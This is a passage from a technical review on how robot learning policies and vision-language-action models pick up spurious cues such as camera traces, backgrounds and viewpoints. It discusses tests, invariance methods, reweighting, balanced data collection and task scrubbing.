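Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained a network to identify which of three large web collections a whole photograph came from. It was correct for 84.7% of new images, where guessing would give 33.3%. Twenty people with a background in machine learning averaged 45.4%, although they could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked. The 14 with experience in computer vision did no better than the rest.

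As a control, Liu and He randomly divided one collection of images into three parts and trained a network to tell them apart. The network did no better than guessing on new images. A robotics engineer can run the same control by randomly dividing the episodes of a single session. Each episode should go entirely into either the training set or the test set, because neighbouring frames are almost identical. A mask whose outline follows the cup is also a problem, because it reveals where the cup was.

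A classifier's failure to identify an image's source proves little unless the classifier is strong. Liu and He's network reached only 43.2% accuracy, lower than the people did, when trained on 10,000 images per collection without augmentation. The same design reached 84.7% with a million images per collection and augmentation.

Repeating the test on altered images can narrow down the kind of cue. Zeng, Yin and Liu did this in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024), using the same three collections and a shorter training run. Accuracy was 82.0% on the original images, 79.2% when only fine detail remained, 69.8% with only a map of which objects were where, and 48.5% with only the average colour. They concluded that the collections differ considerably in content.

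Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, attribute much of the accuracy to image resizing. The collections contain images of different original sizes, and shrinking or enlarging them to a standard size leaves traces. The researchers gave their trained networks 1,000 meaningless textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in one of the collections, and the networks assigned 746 to 831 of them to that collection. Resizing every photograph twice, to blur these traces, cut accuracy from about 85% to about 70%. Both explanations probably hold, since 70% is still far above guessing and a map of objects contains little trace of resizing.

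Liu and He had considered faint traces, such as those left by compression and colour rounding. They added noise and blur to suppress them, and concluded from the high remaining accuracy that such traces were not the main explanation. Their examples did not include resizing. The main attraction of this test is that their classifier could use a cue that experts looking for invisible cues had overlooked.

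The test shows only that a cue is available. The classifier is trained to find anything that reveals the source, but the policy may predict its actions well without the cue. Even finding the cue in the policy's own activations wouldn't show that the policy relies on it. Liu and He took a network trained without source labels, on a task that didn't require telling the collections apart, and fitted only a simple classifier to its output. The classifier still identified the collection 76% to 78% of the time.

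For a robot, an image's source matters when that source predicts the task. Xing and colleagues found that the parts of Open X-Embodiment are much less varied internally than ordinary image collections, so recognising which part an image comes from may be enough to guess what the robot should do. *Data Assessment for Embodied Intelligence* (2025) found that simple image statistics varied little across 21 robot datasets, probably because the cameras, compression and resolution were similar. This is some reassurance, but simple statistics can miss a great deal, as the gap between 48.5% for average colour and 82.0% for full images shows.

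A crossed test can then show whether the policy uses the source. The engineer sets up the scene and camera from one site and gives the instruction from another. If the robot carries out the first site's task, something at that site controls its choice, even if the engineer can't identify it.

### New cameras, sites and operators

Crossing familiar sites does not show how the policy will behave in unfamiliar ones, so the next step is to test it there. If performance drops, the policy depends on something that changed, but the drop does not show what. The cause may not be a spurious cue. Locating a cup requires accounting for the camera's angle, so a new angle can make the policy miss even if it uses no shortcut. It helps to record whether the robot competently does the wrong task or fumbles.

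Changing one thing at a time narrows the search for the cue. If the robot fails in a new kitchen, the engineer can bring in the laboratory's camera and change nothing else. If the robot then succeeds, the camera was at least part of the cause, whether or not anyone can describe the cue it leaves in the images. A new operator may also phrase instructions differently or demonstrate at another pace. To test for these effects, the engineer should watch the robot run, because the copycat problem makes accuracy on recordings misleading.

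Test conditions can also differ in ways nobody intended. According to *Hetero-Associative Visuomotor Memory* (2026), a standard program for running LIBERO renders one group of scenes darker than in the demonstrations, with an average pixel value of 102 instead of 137. An engineer who changed the camera angle in those scenes could blame the angle for a failure that the darkness caused.

Success in new places is good evidence only for similar places. Testing a policy in ten homes with the same model of camera can't show whether it depends on a trace left by that model. The number of sites also matters more than the number of trials. If a policy works at all ten sites in a random sample, it could still fail at up to 26% of sites (at 95% confidence, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05), however many trials the engineer runs at each. To bring that limit below 5%, the policy must work at all 59 sites in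 a random sample.

A small drop in performance doesn't prove understanding either. Grachev and colleagues' retrieval system only reuses recorded actions, yet it lost less performance on altered LIBERO scenes than any of the trained policies.

### Retraining from other seeds

The last test, which is often expensive, is to train the policy several times with different random seeds and compare the resulting policies in the new conditions. Different seeds can lead to different shortcuts. If the retrained policies choose different actions in the same scene, the training data did not determine what to do there. The engineer can notice the disagreement without knowing the cue or the right action.

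Agreement is less informative, because every policy may have learned the same shortcut. This is especially likely with fine-tuned VLAs that start from the same pretrained model, since they inherit whatever its image encoder responds to. A few runs would also miss a rare fault, such as the preference that only one of 512 maze agents showed. At that rate, ten new seeds would have about a 2% chance of producing another agent with that preference.

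Retraining also tests the training procedure, while the person signing off approves one set of weights. If different seeds give different results, it is reasonable to choose the policy that did best at the new sites, but its score there will tend to be too high because those sites were used to select it. To find out how good the policy is, the engineer needs to test it at further sites that were not used to choose it.

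## What must be supplied when the cue is not named

Tests can show that something about a site controls a policy's choices, even if nobody can say what it is. Training the policy to ignore it is harder, because the training examples can't determine which of two equally accurate predictors to reject. Targeted augmentation uses the name of the cue to determine this, so when nobody can name the cue, something else must be supplied.

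### Two explanations for the same data

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove this and illustrate it with a simple case. Each training example has a label and two features, all of which can be 0 or 1. In their experiments, the features are the shape of a handwritten digit and its colour. Half the examples come from each of two sources, but nobody recorded which source each example came from.

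Suppose shape is the stable feature. It determines the label apart from some noise, and matches it 75% of the time in both sources. Colour depends on the label and matches it 80% of the time in one source, 90% in the other, and 85% in the mixture.

Now suppose colour is the stable feature and matches the label 85% of the time in both sources. Shape matches the label 80% of the time in one source and 70% in the other, or 75% in the mixture.

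Under either explanation, shape and colour err independently once the label is fixed, so their probabilities multiply.

| What matches the label | If shape is stable | If colour is stable | Share of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.75 × 0.85 | 0.85 × 0.75 | 0.6375 |
| Shape only | 0.75 × 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.75 | 0.1125 |
| Colour only | 0.25 × 0.85 | 0.85 × 0.25 | 0.2125 |
| Neither | 0.25 × 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.25 | 0.0375 |

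The two explanations produce identical data, so an algorithm that sees only the mixture cannot tell which one is true. More examples would only make its estimates of the same four numbers more precise. If the sources were kept separate, the algorithm could easily tell, because one feature would match the label equally often in both sources and the other would not.

The general theorem concerns data pooled from several environments, meaning sources or conditions, and methods that see only inputs and labels. If the data contain spurious features that occur with the label, there is always another process that would generate exactly the same data, but in which some of those spurious features are stable. "Stable" here means that the feature directly causes the label. The proof swaps the roles of the features, using the fact that any joint distribution can be written as

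P(shape, colour, label) = P(colour) × P(label | colour) × P(shape | label, colour).

The right-hand side describes a process that draws a colour, then a label that depends on the colour, then a shape that depends on both. This process reproduces the original data, but in it colour causes the label.

A method can still succeed under the theorem, but its success depends on something besides the examples. The alternative recipe may also be absurd. For example, nobody believes that an invisible camera trace moved a demonstrator's hand, but that judgement comes from knowing about cameras and people, not from the recordings.

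Lin and colleagues tested several methods on digits generated in both ways. In the test images, the unstable feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

| Test accuracy | Shape is stable | Colour is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Inferred environments (EIIL) | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimization, with real environment labels | 66.4% | 84.7% |

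Ordinary training relied on colour in both datasets because colour was the better predictor in the mixture, while EIIL relied on shape in both. Each method therefore used the right feature in only one dataset, and did so by luck. Their training accuracies hardly differed between the two datasets (86.4% and 86.3% for ordinary training, 72.5% and 74.0% for EIIL), as expected if the data they received were indistinguishable. Only invariant risk minimization, the one method given the source of each example, did well on both.

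### Labels for the source

An environment label records the source, site or session of a training example. With these labels, an algorithm can treat two sets of examples as possibly different, even if no one knows how they differ.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the idea with photographs of cows. If 80% of the cows stand on green pasture in one country's photographs and 90% do in another's, the link between cows and grass varies, so a learner should not rely on it. Researchers usually shuffle their data before training, which discards the record of which country each photograph came from.

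The method splits a predictor into a representation Φ, which extracts features from the input, and a classifier w, which turns those features into an answer. Let Rᵉ be the average loss in environment e. The aim is to

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), subject to w being the best classifier for Φ in every environment.

If Φ includes grass, the best weight to give it differs between the two countries, and no single w satisfies the constraint. Solving this directly is hard, so in practice the method fixes w at 1 and minimises

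Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ‖∇Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² ],

where the gradient is with respect to w. The second term is large when some environment would benefit from a different w, and λ sets how much that matters.

A person supplies the environment labels and the assumption that the intended feature relates to the label in the same way in every environment while the spurious cue does not, without having to mention grass.

The environments also have to differ enough. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that the method works with more than d − r + d/r suitably varied environments, where d is the number of input values and r the number of dimensions that Φ keeps. For 100 inputs and 50 dimensions, that is more than 52. They call this requirement pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments, but they have no equivalent proof for non-linear networks. For recovery, *Is Spurious Correlation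 Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) requires enough diversity that some difference between environments exposes every component of the spurious features.

The method can also fail on robot datasets because the constraint compares environments only where they share feature values. Suppose laboratory A contributed one task and laboratory B another, each filmed with its own camera. A representation that detects only the camera then satisfies the constraint, because the rule "camera A means task A, camera B means task B" is optimal in both laboratories. Labelling the data by laboratory would not help unless the laboratories shared some tasks or cameras.

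*Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance* (Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues, 2023) shows that the method can also be too strict, because it discards useful features whose true relation to the label changes between environments. In the mug example, one household cares whether a mug is glass and another does not, so training for invariance across households would teach the robot to ignore glass in both. Choraria and colleagues instead group environments that share the relation and apply the method within each group. This requires knowing which environments belong together.

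Invariant risk minimization has also had mixed results. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) constructs a simple case in which the method selects an invariant predictor that generalises worse. Choraria and colleagues also cite benchmark results in which carefully tuned ordinary training often outperformed it. Real environment labels make a solution possible in principle, but they don't ensure this method finds it.

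### Minimising the worst group's error

Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, uses labels differently. It chooses the network's parameters θ to

minimise over θ the largest average loss in any group g.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested group DRO on Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show waterbirds on land. Accuracy on the worst group was 60.0% with ordinary training and 76.9% with group DRO. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs used here to recognise hair colour, it was 41.1% with either method. A large network can fit every training example, which leaves no worst group to improve. Stopping training early avoided this problem, and group DRO then reached 86.0% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA.

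Sagawa and colleagues defined each group by its label and spurious cue, such as "waterbird on land", so someone had to name the background before training began.

Using sources as groups would remove the need to name the cue, but minimising the worst group's error can then select the wrong feature. In the example where shape is stable, following colour is right 80% of the time in its worse source, while following shape is right 75% of the time in both, so this objective selects colour. Arjovsky and colleagues prove, under some technical conditions, that objectives of this type are equivalent to reweighting the environments, so they have the same faults as ordinary training.

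### Betting against the easy feature

When nobody recorded the sources, a method can instead rely on an assumption about the cue, usually that the network learns the cue before the intended feature.

In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) trained networks on images of digits, 99% of which had the colour assigned to their digit. When the task was to recognise the digit, accuracy on images without this correlation was only 50.3%, compared with 96.4% after training on unbiased data. When the task was to recognise the colour, the correlation did no harm, and accuracy was 99.97%. Colour is easier to learn, so the networks relied on it even when the digit was the target. When the correlation did harm, the networks learned the examples that followed it first and the exceptions later.

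Learning from Failure trains two networks together. One gives extra weight to examples it already predicts confidently, so it commits to whatever it learned first. The other weights each example by

W = L₁ / (L₁ + L₂),

where L₁ is the loss of the committed network on that example and L₂ is its own. An example on which the cue misleads has a high L₁ and gets a weight close to 1. When colour matched the digit in 99.5% of training images, this raised accuracy from 35.3% to 63.4%.

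*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) simplifies the procedure by training an ordinary network briefly, collecting the training examples it gets wrong, and training a new network with those examples repeated. The first network's mistakes on Waterbirds included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 72.6% to 86.7%, compared with 91.4% for group DRO with full labels. Wen and colleagues follow the same plan when they reweight driving recordings, but for a cue they already knew.

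*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (EIIL; Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021) uses the first network's behaviour to create environment labels. It searches for the division of the data that makes the network's features look as unstable as possible, then passes that division to invariant risk minimization or group DRO. If the network relies on colour alone, the ideal division puts every example whose colour matches the label in one environment and all the others in the second. Colour then matches the label 100% of the time in one environment and 0% in the other, a much sharper contrast than the 80% and 90% in the real environments. This helps explain how EIIL could outperform the real environment labels on the standard coloured digits (68.4% against 65.5% in Creager and colleagues' test).

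All this works only if the first network has learned the spurious cue. Creager and colleagues varied how often the label contradicted the digit's shape. When this happened less than 10% of the time, shape predicted the label better than colour did, and a network trained in the ordinary way learned shape and did well. EIIL then treated shape as the spurious cue and failed. The correction could similarly harm a policy that had already learned the right feature.

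The assumption seems reasonable for a scene's background but more doubtful for a faint trace. A network might learn to recognise the cup first and use the camera trace only later, for a small improvement. Its early mistakes would then be a poor guide to the trace, and the method could suppress the cup instead. Li and colleagues saw a version of this in UrbanCars, where one more pass through the data changed which cue EIIL suppressed.

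Reweighting also needs some training examples in which the spurious correlation fails. In Gerigk and colleagues' robot experiment, the background always matched the instruction, so repeating the examples that a first network got wrong could not have broken the correlation.

### Records such as time and place

After their impossibility result, Lin and colleagues propose ZIN, a method that uses information often included with the data, such as the time or place of a photograph. It needs less human input than methods that require environment labels, because nobody has to decide which times or places form an environment.

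Using only these records, one part of the system learns to divide the examples into a fixed number of environments that make the predictor's features look unstable. The predictor learns to be accurate while keeping its features stable under every such division. The system measures instability by training a separate classifier for each environment and checking how much it improves on a classifier shared by all environments.

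The records must meet two conditions:

- Once the intended feature is known, the records must add no information about the label.
- For every spurious feature, some division based on the records must change its relation to the label.

Lin and colleagues prove that both conditions are necessary in a simplified setting where the method selects features from a list. If the records fail the first condition, the method rejects some intended features, and if they fail the second, it keeps a spurious one.

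They also tested this in a simulation where each example had two map coordinates and the strength of the cue changed along only one of them. With that coordinate as the record, accuracy in the worst test environment was 77.2%. With the other coordinate it was 16.8%, about the same as for ordinary training (16.6%). When the method divided the data by the inputs and labels instead, accuracy was 58.9%.

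In a more realistic test, models learned to classify land cover from satellite data on other continents and were then tested in Africa. Ordinary training reached 58.3%. ZIN reached 66.1% with latitude and longitude as records, but 62.5% with climate measurements, which help predict vegetation directly and so violate the first condition. EIIL reached 64.8% without any records, so the assumption it relies on worked here.

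The choice of records can also come close to naming the cue. In a set of celebrity photographs where smiling correlated with gender, ZIN received annotations such as blond hair and eyeglasses, but not gender. Its accuracy in the worst test environment was 47.6% with one annotation, no better than ordinary training, and 67.3% with seven. Invariant risk minimization reached 75.0% when given environments based on gender, but group DRO reached only 58.1%.

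For a robot, the recording date or the camera's serial number would be a natural record to use. The operator's name is riskier because, if one operator always goes round the table on the left and another on the right, the name predicts the movement even when the cup's position is known. The method could then penalise the policy for using the cup's position.

### Where the name comes back

Researchers must choose settings for these methods, such as how long to train the first network, and have usually done so with a validation set in which each example has a label for the cue. Liu and colleagues measured the effect of tuning for average accuracy instead, using a validation set without those labels.

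| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds, tuned with cue labels | Waterbirds, tuned without | CelebA, tuned with cue labels | CelebA, tuned without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |

Without the labels, both methods did worse than ordinary training tuned with the labels, which had reached 72.6% and 47.2%. On Waterbirds, Just Train Twice kept its full accuracy with a validation set of only 119 labelled pictures. But as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, whoever labels those pictures has to know what the spurious correlation is.

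Much recent work still depends on cue labels. *Sebra* (2025) says that supervised and unsupervised methods both assume a small validation set with cue labels. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses group labels to select the final model for every method it compares, including those designed to train without them. *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning* (2025) treats having no cue labels at any stage, including tuning, as a separate problem that is harder and more realistic. Researchers can instead tune on labels that another model has guessed, but *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) still describes model selection without group labels as non-trivial.

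Some methods that infer the cue do well when it is easy to learn. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) reports a method that raised accuracy from 66.1% to 90.4% without colour labels, on digits whose colour matched the class label in 99.7% of training images. The method's first network trained for only one pass through the data, and its predictions matched the actual colours closely enough to serve as the missing colour labels. A faint cue that a network learns slowly would not offer this advantage.

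Other recent methods are designed to rely less on what a single network infers. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, found that common scores for selecting informative training examples mostly reflect spurious features. They score the difficulty of the intended and spurious features separately, and report better results than existing methods while training on as little as 10% of the data. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) is motivated by the concern that a division inferred from one model's features may mix the cue with noise or ordinary variation in content. Its method takes candidate divisions from several representations and tests each on the model to be corrected. It leaves that model's encoder unchanged, so the intended feature must still be recoverable from the encoder's output.

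Software can also name the cue. *UNMASK* discovers cues in text, writes them as explicit rules, and uses those rules to divide the data into groups for methods that require groups. Explicit rules suit text, where a cue can be the presence of a particular word. It is less clear what rule would describe a pattern spread over thousands of pixels.

The theorem still applies to all of this. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) states that removing an unknown bias requires an assumption about it. The published scores also come from datasets whose cue the researchers could label, because calculating worst-group accuracy requires knowing the groups.

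### A cue that holds in every environment

Suppose colour matched the label 85% of the time in both sources of digits, and shape matched it 75% of the time in both. A method that compares the sources would keep both features, because neither would look unstable, and would follow colour, the better predictor. In a new source where colour matched the label only 10% of the time, the method would be right 10% of the time, while following shape would still be right 75% of the time.

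Lin and colleagues prove the general version for ZIN. If a spurious feature relates to the label in the same way under every available division of the data, including it improves the predictions without reducing stability, so the method selects it. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) similarly requires, for regression, that adding a spurious predictor make the associations differ between environments.

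In CoinRun, running to the right earned the reward in every training level, so treating each level as a separate environment, even with perfect labels, would not reveal that this cue was spurious. Timing cues can also hold across environments, since people tend to move smoothly in every laboratory.

The camera can also produce such a cue. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) lists camera and codec artefacts among the features that can be highly predictive and stable across domains but unrelated to the process of interest. For example, if every site used video compression that left stronger marks behind a fast-moving arm, those marks would reveal the arm's last movement equally well at every site. Changing the tables, lighting and operators would not expose the cue, nor would adding sites that used the same compression.

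Assuming the easy feature is spurious can still help if the cue sometimes fails. Colour contradicts the label in 15% of the digits from each source, so a network that followed colour would make mistakes that a second network could learn from. CoinRun had no such exceptions.

Otherwise, someone has to add an environment in which the cue behaves differently. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) simulates a case in which two sets of features look stable across two environments, and a third environment rules out one of them. Langosco and colleagues did the equivalent by moving the coin, but they knew what to move. Task labels or people's answers about how the robot should behave can provide other information. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* recommends changing the suspected artefact and the suspected true mechanism independently, which requires someone to suspect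 the artefact first.

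## Collecting data and training policies so that unnamed cues lose their value

A team that records its own data can stop a cue from predicting the action, sometimes without knowing what the cue is. If the recordings already exist, the team has to find out or assume which of the features that predict the action are spurious, but it can still change the training objective or limit what the policy receives. All of these options require people to specify something, though not always the cue.

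### Sharing tasks between sources

Large robot datasets combine sub-datasets from different laboratories, each with its own tasks, rooms and cameras. Xing and colleagues worked out how strongly this ties the irrelevant factors v to the relevant factors u. They use entropy, H, which is the average number of bits needed to specify a factor's value, and mutual information, I, which is the number of bits that one factor gives about the other. Their measure of dependence is

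2I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)).

It is 0 when the factors are independent and 1 when each determines the other. Suppose that two sub-datasets of equal size have no tasks and no irrelevant conditions in common, and that u and v are independent inside each. The dependence in the combined data is then

4 / (C + 4),

where C is the sum of the entropies of u and v inside the two sub-datasets.

If each laboratory contributes one task filmed from one angle, C is 0 and the dependence is 1. If each contributes four equally common tasks, filmed equally often from each of four angles, each of the four entropies is 2 bits, so C is 8 bits and the dependence is 1/3.

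The mutual information between angle and task is 1 bit in both cases, because the angle always identifies the laboratory that made the recording. With one task per laboratory, that bit is enough to identify the task. With four, it only narrows eight tasks to four, and the policy has to get the other two bits from the instruction. Having more tasks in each laboratory therefore makes the shortcut less useful without removing it.

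Sharing tasks and camera angles between the laboratories can remove the dependence between task and angle. Xing and colleagues give an upper limit on this dependence, which falls to zero once every task and every angle occurs in both sub-datasets. That limit is wrong in general, because it ignores whether the two laboratories use the shared values equally often. Suppose both record the same two tasks with the same two cameras, choosing task and camera independently. Laboratory A uses task 1 in 90% of its episodes and camera 1 in 90%, while laboratory B uses each in only 10%. In the combined data, 82% of the episodes from camera 1 show task 1, even though the formula gives a limit of zero. A team therefore has to record every combination and balance how often each occurs.

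In an experiment with a real arm, two additions to the training data helped, even though the data were far from balanced. The researchers recorded about 20 demonstrations of each of two tasks, one task with the left camera and the other with the right. They fine-tuned π0 on these and then swapped the cameras. Reviewers watched each trial and scored it 1 if the arm clearly did the wrong task, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous and 0 otherwise, so the shortcut score is not exactly a share of trials.

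| Training data | Shortcut score | Success with cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, one camera each | 0.6 | 20% |
| Plus a third object, recorded with both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| Plus generated pictures of each task from the other camera's angle | 0.15 | 55% |

Because the third object appears with both cameras, each camera is now paired with two instructions, and the policy has to read the instruction to choose between them. A policy could still reproduce every training action with a shortcut, following the instruction when it mentions the third object and otherwise relying on which camera is in use. π0 learned to follow the instruction in every case, perhaps because one rule is simpler than two. Another network might not, and the test was small, with ten trials per condition.

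The generated pictures came from ZeroNVS, a model that redraws a scene from a new angle. For this remedy, someone must first name the viewpoint as the cue. The remedy also creates a new pattern, because each task has real pictures from one angle and generated pictures from the other. A policy that could tell real pictures from generated ones could still work out the task. That might account for the remaining score of 0.15, but nobody has tested it.

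Adding viewpoints can also make things worse. In simulation, the same team trained MiniVLA, a small VLA, on ten tasks divided between two viewpoints. When they gave each task its own viewpoint, success on the crossed test fell to zero. The viewpoint provided 1 of the 3.3 bits needed to identify the task in the first dataset, and all 3.3 in the second.

### Which unnamed cues balanced collection breaks

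Recording the third object with both cameras paired the bridging task with both viewing angles. It also paired the task with each camera's lens, compression and view of whatever lies at the edge of the table, whether or not anybody had noticed these differences. If a team records every task equally often at every site and with every camera, no fixed property of a site or camera can predict the task, so the team has to name only the source of a cue and not the cue itself.

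Randomising the order of tasks makes cues that change over time less useful to a policy. In one part of Open X-Embodiment, the Berkeley AutoLab UR5 data, Xing and colleagues found that the background changed as people moved about and that these changes coincided with changes of task. If the operators had drawn the task for each episode at random, the policy could have inferred little about the task from the background or from anything else that drifted during the day, such as a camera warming up. The drawback is that someone has to reset the table far more often.

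Random order does not remove such links completely. Over n episodes, a cue with two equally common values will typically have a correlation of about 1/√n with the task by chance, which is 0.16 for 40 episodes and 0.03 for 1,000. Among thousands of possible pixel cues, some will have correlations well above that.

Existing collections are far from balanced. Of the 182,158 tasks that Xing and colleagues counted in Open X-Embodiment, only 165 overlapped between sub-datasets. For such data, they tried cutting objects out of images and pasting them into another task's scenes. People have to name the relevant object, and the pasting breaks its link with everything else in the scene. On a real robot arm, this reduced the shortcut score from 0.8 to about 0.25. The pasted object still consists of pixels from its original camera, so any trace the camera left in those pixels would move with the object.

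Balanced data collection cannot remove a cue that the task itself produces. Liu and colleagues give this explanation for why their robot arm reached for distracting objects and lifted its gripper after closing it on nothing. When an operator reaches for a cup, the cup fills the wrist camera's view, so a policy that goes to the most prominent object will match the demonstrations at every site. Every operator also lifts after the gripper closes. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 125 to 1,000 raised the success rate from 30% to 48%, but the arm still went for the distractor in 66% of trials, down from 74%, and lifted after an empty grasp in 80%, down from 86%.

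The distractor problem is easier to fix than the empty grasp, because an engineer can add prominent objects that the robot should ignore. In successful demonstrations, the robot always lifts after closing its gripper, so rebalancing them cannot fix the empty grasp. Someone has to record a robot that misses, reopens its gripper and tries again.

### Penalising visual clues to the task

For existing recordings, Gerigk and colleagues propose a training method called task scrubbing. It is meant to make the images an unreliable guide to which task the robot is doing, so that the policy relies on the instruction instead.

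The method averages the policy's visual features for each example and passes them to a small classifier, which learns to predict the task. Between the classifier and the visual layers sits a gradient-reversal layer. It leaves the features unchanged on the way forward but flips the sign of the training signal on the way back. The classifier therefore minimises its own error, L_task, while the visual layers minimise

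L_action − w · L_task,

where L_action is the ordinary error in predicting actions and w sets the strength of the penalty. Training pushes the visual layers towards features that predict the action but confuse the classifier.

The classifier can use any visual pattern that reveals the task, such as the wall, the camera angle or a compression mark, so nobody has to name the pattern. People label each episode with its task and judge that the picture should not reveal that task. This judgement is reasonable if the scene on the table allows either instruction. It would be wrong for a robot told to "tidy up", because that robot has to look at the table to decide what to do.

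In the main experiment, two simulated tasks had very different camera angles in training, and the crossed test swapped the angles. The figures before and after scrubbing are averages over three seeds.

| Policy | Success when crossed | Shortcut rate | Success on trained pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
| MiniVLA | 0% → 26% | 100% → 0% | 50% → 44% |
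| π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

Scrubbing removed π0's shortcut and barely reduced its performance on the trained pairings, although π0 still failed about half of the crossed trials. The average for π0.5 is misleading because scrubbing worked with two of the seeds, but the policy from the third kept a shortcut rate of about 90%. π0.5 also became noticeably worse at the tasks it had been trained on. On the block-placing task with brown and white backgrounds, its shortcut rate fell only to 39%, and its success on the trained pairings dropped from 97% to 57%.

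In the real-robot test with cup colour and background, one version of SmolVLA went from no successes on the crossed test to success in every trial. Each condition had only one trained policy, so this result does not show how much performance varies between seeds.

Scrubbing does not erase the cue, since simple classifiers fitted after training could still recover the task from the visual features. Gerigk and colleagues propose that the penalty keeps changing how the features encode the task during training, so the policy learns to rely on the instruction, which stays constant. If they are right, fine-tuning the policy later without the penalty could restore a cue's influence.

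The penalty also covers only cues that distinguish one task from another. An empty grasp looks much the same whichever object the robot was meant to pick up, so detecting the habit of lifting after one would not help the classifier tell the tasks apart.

### Setting the strength of the penalty

The best value of w ranged from 0.175 to 12 across policies and tasks. Gerigk and colleagues trained with one seed and chose the value that gave the fewest shortcuts and the most successes on the crossed test. That test requires a known cue, and they acknowledge that nobody yet has a reliable way to set w from the trained pairings alone.

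A team could plant a visible cue, tune w against it and hope that the same value works for cues it does not know about. The real-robot experiment offers some support for this, because the values chosen for simulated camera angles also worked against cup colour and background. But SmolVLA needed a value of 2 for the camera angles and 0.75 for the simulated backgrounds, so a value that suits one cue may be too strong or too weak for another.

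Gerigk and colleagues also developed a measure, the action margin, that estimates reliance on a cue without running the robot. It uses h, the average of the policy's final internal activations for the action, computed on the first frame of an episode. Let c_task be the average of h over training examples with the same instruction, and c_cue its average over training examples with the same visual cue. For a crossed input,

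m = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖.

The margin is −1 if the activations match those for the requested task and +1 if they match those for the task the cue suggests. It ranked 21 combinations of policy and camera separation in nearly the same order as the shortcut rate did (Kendall's τ = 0.83).

The measure needs crossed inputs, which an engineer could create by pairing a recorded frame from one site with an instruction from another. In principle, the engineer could then tune w without knowing what distinguishes the sites. This works only if the robot could carry out that instruction in that scene. Otherwise, the activations may stay close to those for the original task for good reasons.

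Another measure from the same experiments looks less dependable. It is the instruction's share of the total shift in activations caused by the instruction and the visual cue. Simply penalising attention to the images raised this share above 90% for every policy tested, yet π0 still had a shortcut rate of 68%.

### What a different base model changes

VLAs trained on the same recordings can differ greatly in how readily they take a shortcut, but choosing one with better general benchmark scores may not solve the problem. In Gerigk and colleagues' tests with different camera angles, SmolVLA never took the shortcut. Replacing its image-and-text model with PaliGemma, the one used in π0, made it much more susceptible. Qwen2.5-VL also produced a high shortcut rate, even though it had the best average score on general benchmarks of the models they tried.

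SmolVLA's advantage did not carry over to another cue. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, tested six VLAs by asking for a different object in a familiar scene. SmolVLA and two others went to the object that the robot had always picked up in that scene instead of the requested one.

The other three, π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5, did respond to the instruction, but they went to where the requested object had been during training instead of where it was now. Greater reliance on language therefore has drawbacks as well as benefits. In the block-placing experiment, the blue mat was on the left and the red mat on the right, so a policy that had only memorised a movement for each instruction could pass the crossed test.

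In π0.5, the instruction affects the action by two routes. It helps the policy find the named object in the image, and it also influences the action directly. When the requested object was moved, the arm reached it in 29 of 200 trials. Blocking the route through the image cut this to 0, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64. In the original scenes, 199 of 200 reaches were still correct with the direct route blocked. The training data therefore did not show which route determined where the arm went.

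Zhang, Li and colleagues then strengthened the first route and weakened the second at run time, without retraining the policy. Success with moved objects rose from 16.6% to 40.8% on one group of tasks. An existing method that strengthens the whole instruction made some cases worse, reducing correct reaches for one moved soup can from 21 to 5 out of 50. Zhang, Li and colleagues' method still requires people to decide which route to trust, though not to name a visual cue.

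A wider comparison suggests that no current model is likely to be safe by default. *Correcting Where, Preserving How* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changed one element of a training task at a time, such as the object, its destination or the scene.

| Model | Success on original tasks | Success after one change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.6% | 14.0% |
| X-VLA | 97.6% | 20.6% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 94.6% | 13.0% |
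| π0.5 | 94.0% | 39.0% |
| π0 | 86.0% | 8.5% |

Some of these failures may not involve a shortcut, since a quarter of the changed tasks used an object the robot had never handled. But the models also did poorly with familiar objects, and this weakness did not show in their scores on the original tasks.

### Listing kinds of change instead of cues

In Kim and colleagues' method, Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead (DILL), the designers instead list the kinds of visual change that should not affect the action, without saying which of them predicts the task in a particular dataset.

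The list has four families: changes of viewpoint; changes to the surroundings, such as background and lighting; differences between cameras, such as sensor noise and colour response; and damage to the picture, such as blur and compression. It includes kinds of trace that people cannot see in an ordinary picture, but somebody still had to know that cameras and compression leave such traces.

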